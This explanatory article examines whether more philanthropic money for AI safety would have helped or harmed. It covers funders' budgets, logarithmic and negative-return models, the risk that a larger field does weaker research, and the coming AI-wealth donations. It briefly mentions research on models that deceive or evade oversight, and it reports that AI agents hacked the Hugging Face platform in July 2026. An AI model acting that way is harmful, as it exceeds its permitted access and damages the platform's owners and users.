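# Would More Money for AI Safety Have Helped? Diminishing and Negative Returns to Additional Funding

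## The dispute over whether AI safety could have used more money

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study why models deceive or evade oversight, and design controls for systems that nobody fully trusts. Policy work covers regulation, agreements between countries and tracking how fast AI improves. Most of the remaining work is training. MATS, a mentorship programme for new safety researchers, was taking more than 100 people a year, according to Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). Berger heads Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field.

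Little AI safety work outside the AI companies earns revenue, so it depends on donors. Critics have long said that the biggest donors spent far too little. One reply is that more money would have achieved little, and a stronger one is that it would have done harm. Much of the dispute is about past spending, but the same arguments apply to how to use a very large sum that may reach philanthropy over the next few years.

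### Who pays for the work

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Much of this money goes to global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training programmes and career support) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

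No other philanthropic funder has come close to that. The table draws on the funders' own statements, *AI safety funder bulletin* (a mid-2026 digest whose numbers are often best guesses), and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorts one fund's grants by subject.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Recent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | $351 million for AI safety in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
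| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | Over $60 million in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $34 million in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | Up to $100 million planned for 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Individual donors and larger funders | About $6 million a year in the past, in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 |
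| OpenAI Foundation | A 26% stake in OpenAI | $1 billion planned for 2026 across all its causes |

Unusually, SFF uses temporary recommenders, rather than permanent programme staff, to decide where Tallinn's money goes. LTFF matters more than one would expect from its budget, because it funds individuals and new projects that are too small for the big funders to consider.

Governments and companies pay for safety work too. The United States, Britain and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes, though Berger told Smith in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that they have struggled to keep staff. AI companies employ their own safety researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) in-house because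 the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

That leaves donors to fund work that companies have no reason to buy, or that an outsider ought to do. One example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in as one of two main outside investigators when AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger told Smith that such an organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support."

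### The charge, and three different replies to it

The critics start from the funders' own beliefs. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and warned that a serious accident or misuse could be a global catastrophe. Yet in one tally of the funder's grants database, last updated in January 2025, AI safety received about $336 million out of $2.8 billion, or 12%. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that if Open Philanthropy could eventually spend more than $20 billion, then $150 million a year on AI risk was less than 1% of that total. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy expected powerful AI too late, rated the danger too low, and let both errors control the funding. Berger has since conceded that spending on technical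 safety in 2024 was too slow.

Some people who replied to Yudkowsky's post rejected this account of what the staff believed. One wrote that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with short timelines and a high risk of misaligned AI. That may well be right, but the critics object to the size of the AI budget, not to which scenarios it targeted.

Defenders of the budget tend to run together three replies that need quite different evidence.

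The mildest reply is that there was nothing good left to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave this some support in a forum comment. He wrote that when the team tried to find out which opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. But he also agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back. The two observations are hard to separate, since a funder that can barely staff its search will not find much. Establishing this reply would require a record of what a well-staffed search found and rejected. The record would also have to cover organisations that could have existed but did not, because a funder that practises active grantmaking spots gaps, recruits founders and helps to build organisations. For such a funder, a lack of applications is weak evidence that there was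 nothing good to fund.

Another reply is that good projects were available, but the money did more good in other causes or will do more good later. This is hard to test because the causes lack a common measure. Berger's 2025 review cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that chlorinating water cuts deaths among children under five by 12%, but nobody has a similar estimate for a paper on deceptive models. Open Philanthropy's response was "worldview diversification", which means dividing its money among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving it all to the one that looks best. It argued that this maximises expected value under certain assumptions, and that people with different values would probably agree to it if they did not know in advance whose values would prevail. Those arguments do not explain why the AI share was 12% and not 30%. By 2025 the share was about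 a third, based on the $351 million and the total of just over $1 billion in Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*, although the older tally may not cover the same kinds of grant.

The "later" half of this reply is sound in principle. A donor with a fixed fortune should move money from years when the last dollar does little to years when it does more. Tuna and Moskovitz mean to give their fortune away within their lifetimes, so a dollar they spent in 2018 is unavailable in 2027. But applying the principle requires forecasting both the quality of future projects and the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Coefficient Giving now argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It reached that view after its AI timelines had shortened and when new donors seemed likely, so the view doesn't by itself show that the earlier caution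 was wrong.

The harshest reply is that extra money would have done harm. In economic terms, this means that the marginal return, the good done by the next dollar, would have been negative. Showing that the next grant on the list was weak doesn't establish this, since the money might only have been wasted on a dull paper that nobody read. Extra money could also have done harm while excellent projects went unfunded, if careless donors had spent it on damaging ones. Supporting the harm claim requires an account of how the grants would have caused damage and some reason to think the damage would have outweighed the good.

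### How safety work could do harm

A June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, lists ways AI safety might backfire. Its author wrote it after looking for a good list and not finding one.

Policy work on AI safety can make matters worse through bad regulation, and a campaign can raise the odds of conflict between great powers or turn AI into a partisan issue. Concentrating control over AI makes authoritarian rule easier, but spreading it out makes misuse easier. Activists can turn people against their own cause. Even preventing a takeover by AI might allow a takeover by humans using AI, which could be worse. Efforts to control AI systems might make those systems hostile, and if the systems have interests that count morally, controlling them might wrong them.

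The remaining entries bear more directly on money. Misleading or useless work can give companies and the public a false sense of security. A field may lose some of its honesty as it grows and professionalises. Safety work can also speed up AI itself through its technical results, the people it trains, or the attention it draws to the technology. The author's most pointed example is that AI safety activity contributed in varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

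The author is still about 60% confident that the field has been net positive so far, but adds that this figure would shift easily. The post also quotes Karnofsky, who thinks the odds that such work turns out well are barely above even, worse than 51 to 49, and who does the work anyway. His position is consistent, because a small tilt in the odds can be enough to justify an action that could do great good or great harm.

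The list is weaker evidence for the harm reply than it looks. The 60% is a judgement on everything the field has done, while the dispute is about additional funding. Most of the entries also concern which work people do, not how much. A badly drafted law, for example, does damage whether the field that promoted it spends $50 million a year or $500 million.

In the discussion under the 2025 post, Yudkowsky argued that funders who think the danger is remote and pay for papers just in case tend to get papers that do more harm than good. Someone who holds that view can think the old budgets reflected a terrible misjudgement and still not want the same funders to have doubled them.

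More money can cause harm, or at least waste, in five ways. The average quality of research can fall as a field takes in more people and projects (dilution). Higher pay can attract people who want the salary more than they want the problem solved. Work funded as safety can contribute to more powerful AI (capability spillover). People can present work, products or companies as advancing safety when they do little or nothing to advance it (safety-washing). Finally, grantmakers, who find, judge and shape grants for a donor, can run out of time, leaving money idle or granted with less scrutiny.

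### The money that may be coming

Until recently, the dispute was mainly about one couple's fortune. That changed when Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The day before, it had sold shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Three streams of giving depend on the company's shares.

The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing with regulators describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, so they are not legally binding. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes valued that stake at about $74 billion on November 23, and the board may add another 2% of the company each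 time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. Canelakes cites an estimate of about $23 billion for their pledges and about $53 billion for the match.

OpenAI's foundation also holds a large stake, 26% of the company. Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued it at about $220 billion, while Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put it at $130 billion, so the figure depends heavily on the valuation used. Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that AI wealth would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away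 about $37 billion, roughly 6% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. The estimate predates Anthropic's debut and already includes the founders' pledge, so the newer figures cannot be added to it. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought a 10% spending rate was reasonable but warned that all the money depends on two volatile companies.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and no one knows how much. Anthropic says its fund could, for example, make large gifts to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, and help workers displaced by AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some policy work. AI resilience is one of the OpenAI Foundation's four causes. Even so, a small fraction of the money would greatly increase the field's funding. Three percent of $37 billion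 is $1.1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, its largest year by far.

Critics are already pressing the OpenAI Foundation as they once pressed Open Philanthropy. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that the foundation will fail its mission unless it uses a substantial part of its wealth very soon. The $1 billion the foundation plans to give in 2026 is less than 0.5% of its stake, by Ransohoff's valuation.

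The Anthropic money will take longer to arrive. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that some of the co-founders' shares may stay locked up until that November. Employees can also put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give immediate tax relief but set no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

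## Falling returns, low returns and negative returns

If the new AI fortunes doubled the field's budget, the last dollar would almost certainly do less good than the last dollar does now. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, and it applies to nearly everything people spend money on. It is no reason by itself to stop spending, because each further dollar still does some good. Funders stop well before the good runs out because their money has other uses. A funder's bar is the lowest expected good per dollar at which it will still make a grant. A grant just below the bar may be worthwhile, but the funder has something better to do with the money. A negative marginal return is different because it means that an additional dollar does more harm than good.

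### Logarithmic returns

Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. In a series of essays that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out what returns to expect from work on problems whose difficulty is this uncertain.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending some amount D solves such a problem and spending less achieves nothing. He considers cases where D is so uncertain that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing it. A person's beliefs about D then form a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. He simplifies the hump to a flat box that runs from x, the least that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the most it could plausibly need. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the share of the box to the left of z, which is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x). Each extra dollar raises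 that chance by about 1 / (z · ln(y/x)), which halves whenever total spending doubles.

If the plausible range runs from $10 million to $10 billion, every doubling within it adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds the same amount as going from $100 million to $200 million, but costs ten times as much.

Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for whole fields of problems, and AI safety is such a field. He assumes that difficulties vary over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If people solve the easy problems first, each batch of problems costs about ten times as much as the last and brings roughly the same benefit. The law is only approximate. He tried it on a toy field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5%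 harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. When spending doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4. Under the law, it would have fallen by a factor of 2.

He also warned that the law can fail near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety was arguably near its beginning when Open Philanthropy set the budgets now in dispute. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that returns might even have risen over the first $100 million or the first 100 people.

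Research with a small chance of success can still be worth funding if the benefit would be large. Cotton-Barratt used nuclear fusion as an example. He assumed that research spending was $5 billion a year, that success would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, and that there was an even chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount spent so far. His formula gives $22 of benefit per dollar. The critics of the AI safety budget are in effect making the same calculation with human survival as the benefit. They think that even after returns have fallen a long way, the next dollar should be worth spending by almost any standard.

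### Duplicated effort

In Cotton-Barratt's formula, z is total spending to date, so the formula is a poor guide to a single year's budget. If a field has already spent $1 billion and doubles this year's budget from $100 million to $200 million, the value of the next dollar falls by only about 8% under the formula. People who fear a rapid expansion usually worry instead that too many people will be doing the same thing at the same time.

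Growth economists have a standard way to represent this. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) writes the growth rate of ideas as R^λ · A^(−β), where R is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas. β captures depletion, meaning that the next proportional improvement gets harder as people discover more. λ captures duplication; when it is below one, doubling the number of researchers at a given moment less than doubles the rate of innovation.

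*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that value, twice as many researchers produce 1.7 times as much, and ten times as many produce 5.6 times as much. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), the exponents on research inputs add up to 0.8. These are assumptions about whole economies, and returns in AI safety could fall faster or more slowly.

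Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call duplication the "stepping on toes" effect. Firms may race each other to a patent, or two researchers may independently make the same improvement to inkjet printing. From estimates of the return on research and development, they put a plausible lower bound on λ at about 0.5. They found that an economy with that much duplication usually still spends too little on research. In one typical calibration with λ at 0.5, the ideal share of output going to research was about 1.7 times what the market would choose, mainly because inventors capture only part of the value they create. Overspending appeared only when duplication was extreme and interest rates were very high.

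Foundations do not set their budgets by what they can earn from an invention, so the 1.7 figure does not apply to philanthropy. The calculation still shows that real duplication can lower returns even when total spending is far too low.

A logarithm and a positive power of R both increase as R grows, so in both models more money always does some good. Anyone who thinks extra funding does harm has to add that harm to the model separately.

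### A worked example

Suppose a field spends S million dollars over a fixed period. This spending does 100·ln(S) units of good, but each million also does 0.2 units of harm. The net marginal return is then 100/S − 0.2 units per million. Suppose also that the funder's bar is 0.5 units per million, which is what it could achieve by spending elsewhere.

| Spending | Benefit | Harm | Net value | Net good from the next $1 million |
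|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 460.5 | 20.0 | 440.5 | 0.80 |
| $143 million | 496.2 | 28.6 | 467.6 | 0.50 |
| $300 million | 570.4 | 60.0 | 510.4 | 0.13 |
| $500 million | 621.5 | 100.0 | 521.5 | 0 |
| $1 billion | 690.8 | 200.0 | 490.8 | −0.10 |

The zero point of a logarithm is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows matter.

The funder should stop near $143 million, where the next million does 0.5 units of good. Extra money becomes harmful only above $500 million. Between $100 million and $500 million, the total value of the field rises by about 81 units, and two-thirds of that gain comes from spending above $143 million.

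Going on to $500 million would still be a mistake. The last $357 million would add 54 units of good, while the same money spent elsewhere at the funder's bar would produce 179. The AI safety grants would therefore be wasteful, because the funder would forgo about 125 units, but they would do no net harm.

Past $500 million, the total value falls slowly as spending rises. At $1 billion the field is still worth 50 units more than it was at $100 million, and spending would have to reach about $1.43 billion before that gain disappeared. Negative marginal returns are therefore a reason to cut spending back to $500 million, but they don't mean the field should have stayed small.

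The harm figure also affects the second threshold much more than the first. If harm were only 0.05 per million, the funder should stop at $182 million and money would turn harmful at $2 billion. With harm at 0.4 per million, the figures are $111 million and $250 million. This eightfold increase in harm lowers the stopping point by $71 million and the point where money turns harmful by $1.75 billion. Grantmakers can therefore have a decent idea of when to stop without knowing much about harm, but to say that more money would have been damaging, they need a good estimate of harm, which is much harder to get.

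In practice, harm is also unlikely to grow in proportion to spending. If most of it comes from a few bad grants, a funder that can recognise and avoid them can spend much more before an extra dollar does more harm than good.

### A spending model without harm

Leaving out the harm that extra funding can do can make a large increase look clearly worthwhile. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how fast funders should spend to make artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) go well. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on this each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

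In their model, money buys research and influence over AI development. They guess that doubling a year's spending on research makes research grow 23% faster, and that doubling spending on influence makes influence grow 15% faster. Returns to both diminish steeply but never reach zero.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was delighted that funders could do so much more good just by lowering their bar, but also thought the gain looked small beside all the other mistakes the community was probably making. At the same time, the reader felt that lowering the bar so far would clearly be a terrible idea, so something in the model had to be wrong. When someone asked whether the reader expected the extra money to do much less good, no good or actual harm, the reader settled on harm, and suggested that the effective altruism movement might get a reputation for being "ridiculously profligate".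 The reader also wondered whether funders were already paying for everything that looked worthwhile, since the model assumes an endless supply of projects of declining quality.

The reader's intuition about reputation is weak evidence that heavier spending would have backfired, but the reader had found a real gap. The model has no term for harm, so its recommended spending stays the same however harmful the extra spending is. Another commenter thought the general approach was sound but found errors large enough to make the numbers unreliable, including a result that depended on the units used for money. The modelers replied that the error with units did not affect their main results.

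### Curves that move

If better AI models tripled the benefit term in the worked example, to 300·ln(S), and left the harm unchanged, both thresholds would triple too. Funding should then stop near $429 million, and extra money would become harmful only above $1.5 billion. At a budget of $300 million, the next million would do 0.8 units of good, up from 0.13, which was far below the bar.

According to Berger, his staff saw in early 2025 that more capable models were making empirical safety research more tractable. He says the field had previously lacked useful research paradigms, but now mainly lacked money and people. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants that year. A judgement in 2022 that the next grant was weak could therefore have been correct at the time but a bad guide to 2025.

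The harm from badly aimed funding can also grow. If stronger models made each million dollars of it three times as damaging, the point at which money becomes harmful would stay at $500 million, and funding should stop near $273 million.

Spending also shifts the curve over time. A field's absorptive capacity is how much it can spend in a given period before returns fall below the bar. A funder with one year to spend its budget is mostly limited to existing people and organisations, but over five years it can pay for training and then fund the people it trained. Suppose the capacity in the first year is $143 million, as in the original example, and spending on training raises the benefit term by 25% a year. The field can then absorb about $349 million in the fifth year and about $1.17 billion over all five years, compared with $714 million if nothing had grown.

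Berger recalls that when his organisation made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what later became MATS, the mentorship programme was a side project of some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS could not have used $20 million that year, but it now has a few dozen full-time employees and can use far more money.

Berger quotes the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who observed that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Berger is unsure how long this will stay true as AI speeds up. If the critical period is two years away, most of the capacity built over five years would come too late to help.

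### Equal margins and missing applications

Coefficient Giving has tried to put its money where the next dollar does the most good. Berger describes this as equalising marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them. If the next million does 0.8 units of good in one fund and 0.5 in another, the funder moves money from the second to the first. Marginal returns then fall in the first fund and rise in the second, and the funder stops when they match. The average grant can still be much better in one fund than in the other. A cause may have excellent early grants and still get a small budget because its marginal returns fall quickly.

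If the funder's total budget grows, the funder can spend further down every curve, and the bar falls. In the original example, a bar of 0.2 would justify spending $250 million.

All this assumes that the funder can tell how returns change as funding grows. In his 2026 letter, Berger writes that many of the organisation's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar for funding. But staff had to recruit a founder or more or less incubate the grantee themselves before there was anything to fund.

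Suppose a grantmaker ranks the applications on file and adds up the requests until she reaches the funding bar, and the total is $143 million. That total measures only how much this year's applicants can absorb, which depends on how hard her foundation has looked for applicants and how many groups it has helped to start.

What people apply for also depends on what they think a funder wants. Good Ventures had said that it was the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that this should make little practical difference, because millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work. His team had searched for years and found only a few opportunities above its bar. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy never met most of the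 people who could do good work in the area, partly because of its own earlier choices, and that the funding situation discouraged founders from starting. Muehlhauser asked the critic to refer such people to him. Either account could explain why there were so few applicants, and a longer search by the same team would do little to show which is right.

Berger's remark is imperfect evidence because he was describing the best grants and didn't say how many organisations staff had tried and failed to create. Measuring good per grant dollar also leaves out the founder's and grantmaker's time, which may be the scarcest inputs. A defender of the old budgets could agree with Berger and still argue that more money alone would not have produced the successful organisations. That is a serious argument, but anyone who makes it accepts that excellent projects were possible.

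### When the next dollar is someone else's

Coefficient Giving writes in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can typically point outside donors to grants it believes are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. This seems to show that good projects were left unfunded.

Part of the reason is that Good Ventures won't support some strong projects, such as conservative policy groups. Policy groups also benefit from funders who suit their politics or region, such as European donors for a European group. New funders may notice what Coefficient Giving has missed. Coefficient Giving also thinks the field as a whole has too little money. It estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024.

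Many grantees also want less than half of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from elsewhere can allow them to take about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Donors can easily overcount the benefit of this match. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal dollar does one unit of good, and a dollar given to a policy group does two. An outside dollar to the group brings in another from Good Ventures, and together they do four units. But Good Ventures' dollar would have done one unit elsewhere, so the outside donor can take credit for only three. If the group were only as good as Good Ventures' usual marginal grant, the donor's credit would be one unit, the same as without a match.

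Coefficient Giving's 2–5 times estimate is some evidence against the view that nothing good was left to fund, because it implies that projects well above its main funder's bar were waiting for money. It is much weaker evidence that Good Ventures itself should have spent more, since many of these projects needed a different donor. The estimate also compares AI safety grants with each other, not with malaria nets. Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind the range, and it was writing to attract donors. The range also does not show how much money could be spent at that rate of return. Coefficient Giving was advising just over 20 individual donors on AI safety at the time, and the multiple would presumably shrink if several billion dollars more arrived.

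Extra funding can also achieve less than it appears to because of how other people react. Cotton-Barratt assumed for simplicity that other funders would not respond to extra spending, but noted that it might draw them in or lead them to give less. *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post, applies the same concern to safety work that AI companies find commercially useful. If a company would have paid for the research anyway, a donor who funds it mostly saves the company money. The return is then close to zero, or negative if the company spends the savings on something dangerous. The argument is much weaker for work that reduces the risk of extinction and does little for a company's business.

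## Whether a larger field does weaker research

A bigger AI safety field would probably do worse research on average. A funder takes the strongest people first, so later recruits tend to be weaker. Experienced researchers then have more newcomers to train, newcomers crowd into topics that are easy to explain and publish, and readers must get through more weak papers to find a good one. Weaker recruits still add something, so their weakness alone would only make the field's output grow by less with each recruit. Overstretched mentors and overlooked good papers are more worrying, because they reduce what the existing researchers achieve.

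### Taking the next 5% of applicants

Suppose applicants' ability is normally distributed and a funder can observe it perfectly. The top 5% then average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the next 5% average 1.45. Research output is probably much more unequal than ability. If a person with ability a produces e^a units of research, each extra standard deviation multiplies output by about 2.7. The top 5% then average 8.6 units and the next 5% average 4.3. Doubling the intake from 5% to 10% of applicants raises total output by about 50% but lowers output per researcher by a quarter.

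A field gains less from adding researchers when it depends more heavily on its top researchers. If each standard deviation of ability multiplied a researcher's output by 7.4 (e squared), doubling the intake would raise total output by only about 20%.

Real funders judge applicants from CVs, work tests and references, and they make mistakes. The table compares perfect judgement, a score that correlates at 0.5 with true ability, and random selection.

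| How the funder selects | Output per person, first 5% | Output per person, next 5% | Rise in total output from doubling the intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of ability | 8.6 | 4.3 | 50% |
| Score with a correlation of 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 72% |
| At random | 1.6 | 1.6 | 100% |

A funder with the noisy score gets less from the people it supports. But it loses less by going further down its list, because many people it ranked lower are as good as those it ranked higher. Better judgement would still help this funder more than a bigger intake. Perfect knowledge would roughly double the output of the first 5%, while doubling the intake would add 72%.

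This is less clear if progress depends on breakthroughs. Suppose that only people more than three standard deviations above the mean, about one applicant in 740, can make one. A funder that could rank applicants perfectly would have all of these people in its first 5% and would gain nothing by taking more applicants. With the noisy score, the first 5% contains about half of them and the first 10% about two-thirds. Doubling the intake therefore gives the field about a third more chances at a breakthrough, which could justify taking many mediocre recruits.

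All these figures hold the pool of applicants fixed. If twice as many equally good people apply, the field can double without lowering its standards. Money can enlarge the pool, though higher pay may attract people who care less about the problem.

### How newcomers can hold back everyone else

In the selection example, an extra recruit never reduces the total, so growth does net harm only if it makes the other researchers less productive. With perfect selection, a doubled field produces 1.5 times as much before any crowding, so crowding would have to cut every researcher's output by more than a third. With the noisy score, it would have to cut their output by 42%.

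A larger field may do weaker research if its best researchers spend their time mentoring recruits. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has written that producing a researcher takes a long time, that the drop-out rate is high, and that training often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors. In the example, a mentor from the top 5% gives up half her time to make one recruit from the next 5% productive, and the field roughly breaks even in the first year. The field gains if the recruit then needs less help and there is still time for the later work to matter.

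MATS does not seem to be running out of mentors. The analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. That ratio is generous, but it doesn't show how many hours each mentor gives or whether recent mentors are as good as the early ones.

Newcomers also need results that an employer or conference will recognise, and they can get them faster in some topics than in others. A September 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed technical safety organisations by topic and estimated the staff at each. Its estimates total 122 people in active interpretability groups and eight in active groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. The categories are crude because each organisation gets one label, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. Crowding could explain the imbalance,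 but researchers may also have tried agent foundations, found it unproductive and moved on.

Weak papers can do harm even if nobody believes them, because they take time to read. Suppose a field publishes 200 papers a year, half of them good, and a researcher has time to read all 200. The field then grows to 1,000 papers a year, of which 150 are good. If she still reads 200, picked at random, she reads about 30 good papers instead of 100, even though the field now produces 50 more of them.

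Reviewers can prevent this loss without being very accurate. If they accept 80% of the good papers and 10% of the weak ones, 205 papers remain, 120 of them good. Our reader can read nearly all of these and sees about 117 good papers, more than before the field grew.

AI safety has less of this filtering than most sciences. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field has built its own system in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect very powerful AI within two years may feel they have no time to write. Machine learning as a whole has largely abandoned journals too, but its main conferences still reject about three-quarters of submissions.

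### Evidence from larger sciences

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested whether a very large number of papers keeps new ideas from getting noticed. They used 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations linking them. They theorize that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to famous papers, which pushes authors to stay close to those papers. They also theorize that new ideas that arrive too quickly compete with one another, so none holds attention long enough to spread through the field.

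The citation patterns fit the theory. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next year's was 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

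Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper scores above zero if more later papers cite it without the work it built on than cite both. The last column below is their estimated share of highly disruptive papers (the top 5% by this measure across the dataset) multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers a year in the subject | Share scoring above zero | Share that is highly disruptive | Implied number of highly disruptive papers |
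|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of papers that are highly disruptive falls sharply, but their number still rises. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 papers yields only 1.7 times as many highly disruptive ones, so returns diminish severely but don't turn negative. The measure of disruptiveness is also imperfect. Longer reference lists make later papers more likely to cite both a work and its predecessors, which lowers the work's score even if it is just as original.

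Age is another possible explanation, since fields usually get larger as they get older. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and adjusted for the calendar year. In that comparison, a tenfold rise in papers increased the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold rise would add 0.18, much less than the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. They also say they cannot directly rule out a more benign explanation, in which a small, new field tries various approaches, settles on a fruitful one and grows because of it.

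AI safety is young enough for that explanation to fit, and it is also small. If 600 technical researchers each produced two papers a year, the field would publish 1,200, near the bottom of the range in the table. Many of these papers compete for attention with the rest of machine learning, and artificial intelligence was already one of the ten largest subjects in the data. But safety funding adds little to the total number of AI papers, so cutting it would hardly help anyone get noticed.

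In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) instead measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the effective number of researchers. They found steep declines across industries, products and firms. Continuing to double computer chip density, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means that research productivity in that field fell by about 7% a year over four decades.

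The result is often cited as evidence that science is getting worse, but much depends on how productivity is measured. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If transistor density doubled every two years for 40 years, it rose about a millionfold. The number of transistors each researcher added to a chip in a year would then have risen by a factor of more than 50,000, even as productivity measured by percentage growth fell by a factor of 18.

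This evidence also concerns problems getting harder rather than recruits getting weaker. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which partly adjusts for quality. A small, young field may still have many of its easier discoveries ahead of it, and better AI models can make old problems easier to study. AI safety also has no agreed measure of progress comparable to chip density, so nobody can calculate whether its productivity is rising or falling.

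### How quickly AI safety has grown

The September 2025 forum post estimated that the field had the equivalent of 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in the same author's 2022 estimates. If both technical estimates are right, at least half of the technical staff in 2025 had joined since 2022.

The estimates are rough. The author found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and guessed how many staff worked on safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the method counts people at organisations with an AI safety label and misses academics who do the same work elsewhere. The list gave that centre 10 people, but the researcher thought 18 was closer. The list also overcounted in places. Apart Research appeared twice, and someone at a Cambridge centre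 listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The growth rate is even less reliable. The post's estimate that technical staff grew 21% a year assumes that each organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind therefore counts as 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010, which inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower than it was. But some of the apparent doubling since 2022 may come from a more thorough search. In 2026 another forum user extrapolated the total to about 1,400, and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low.

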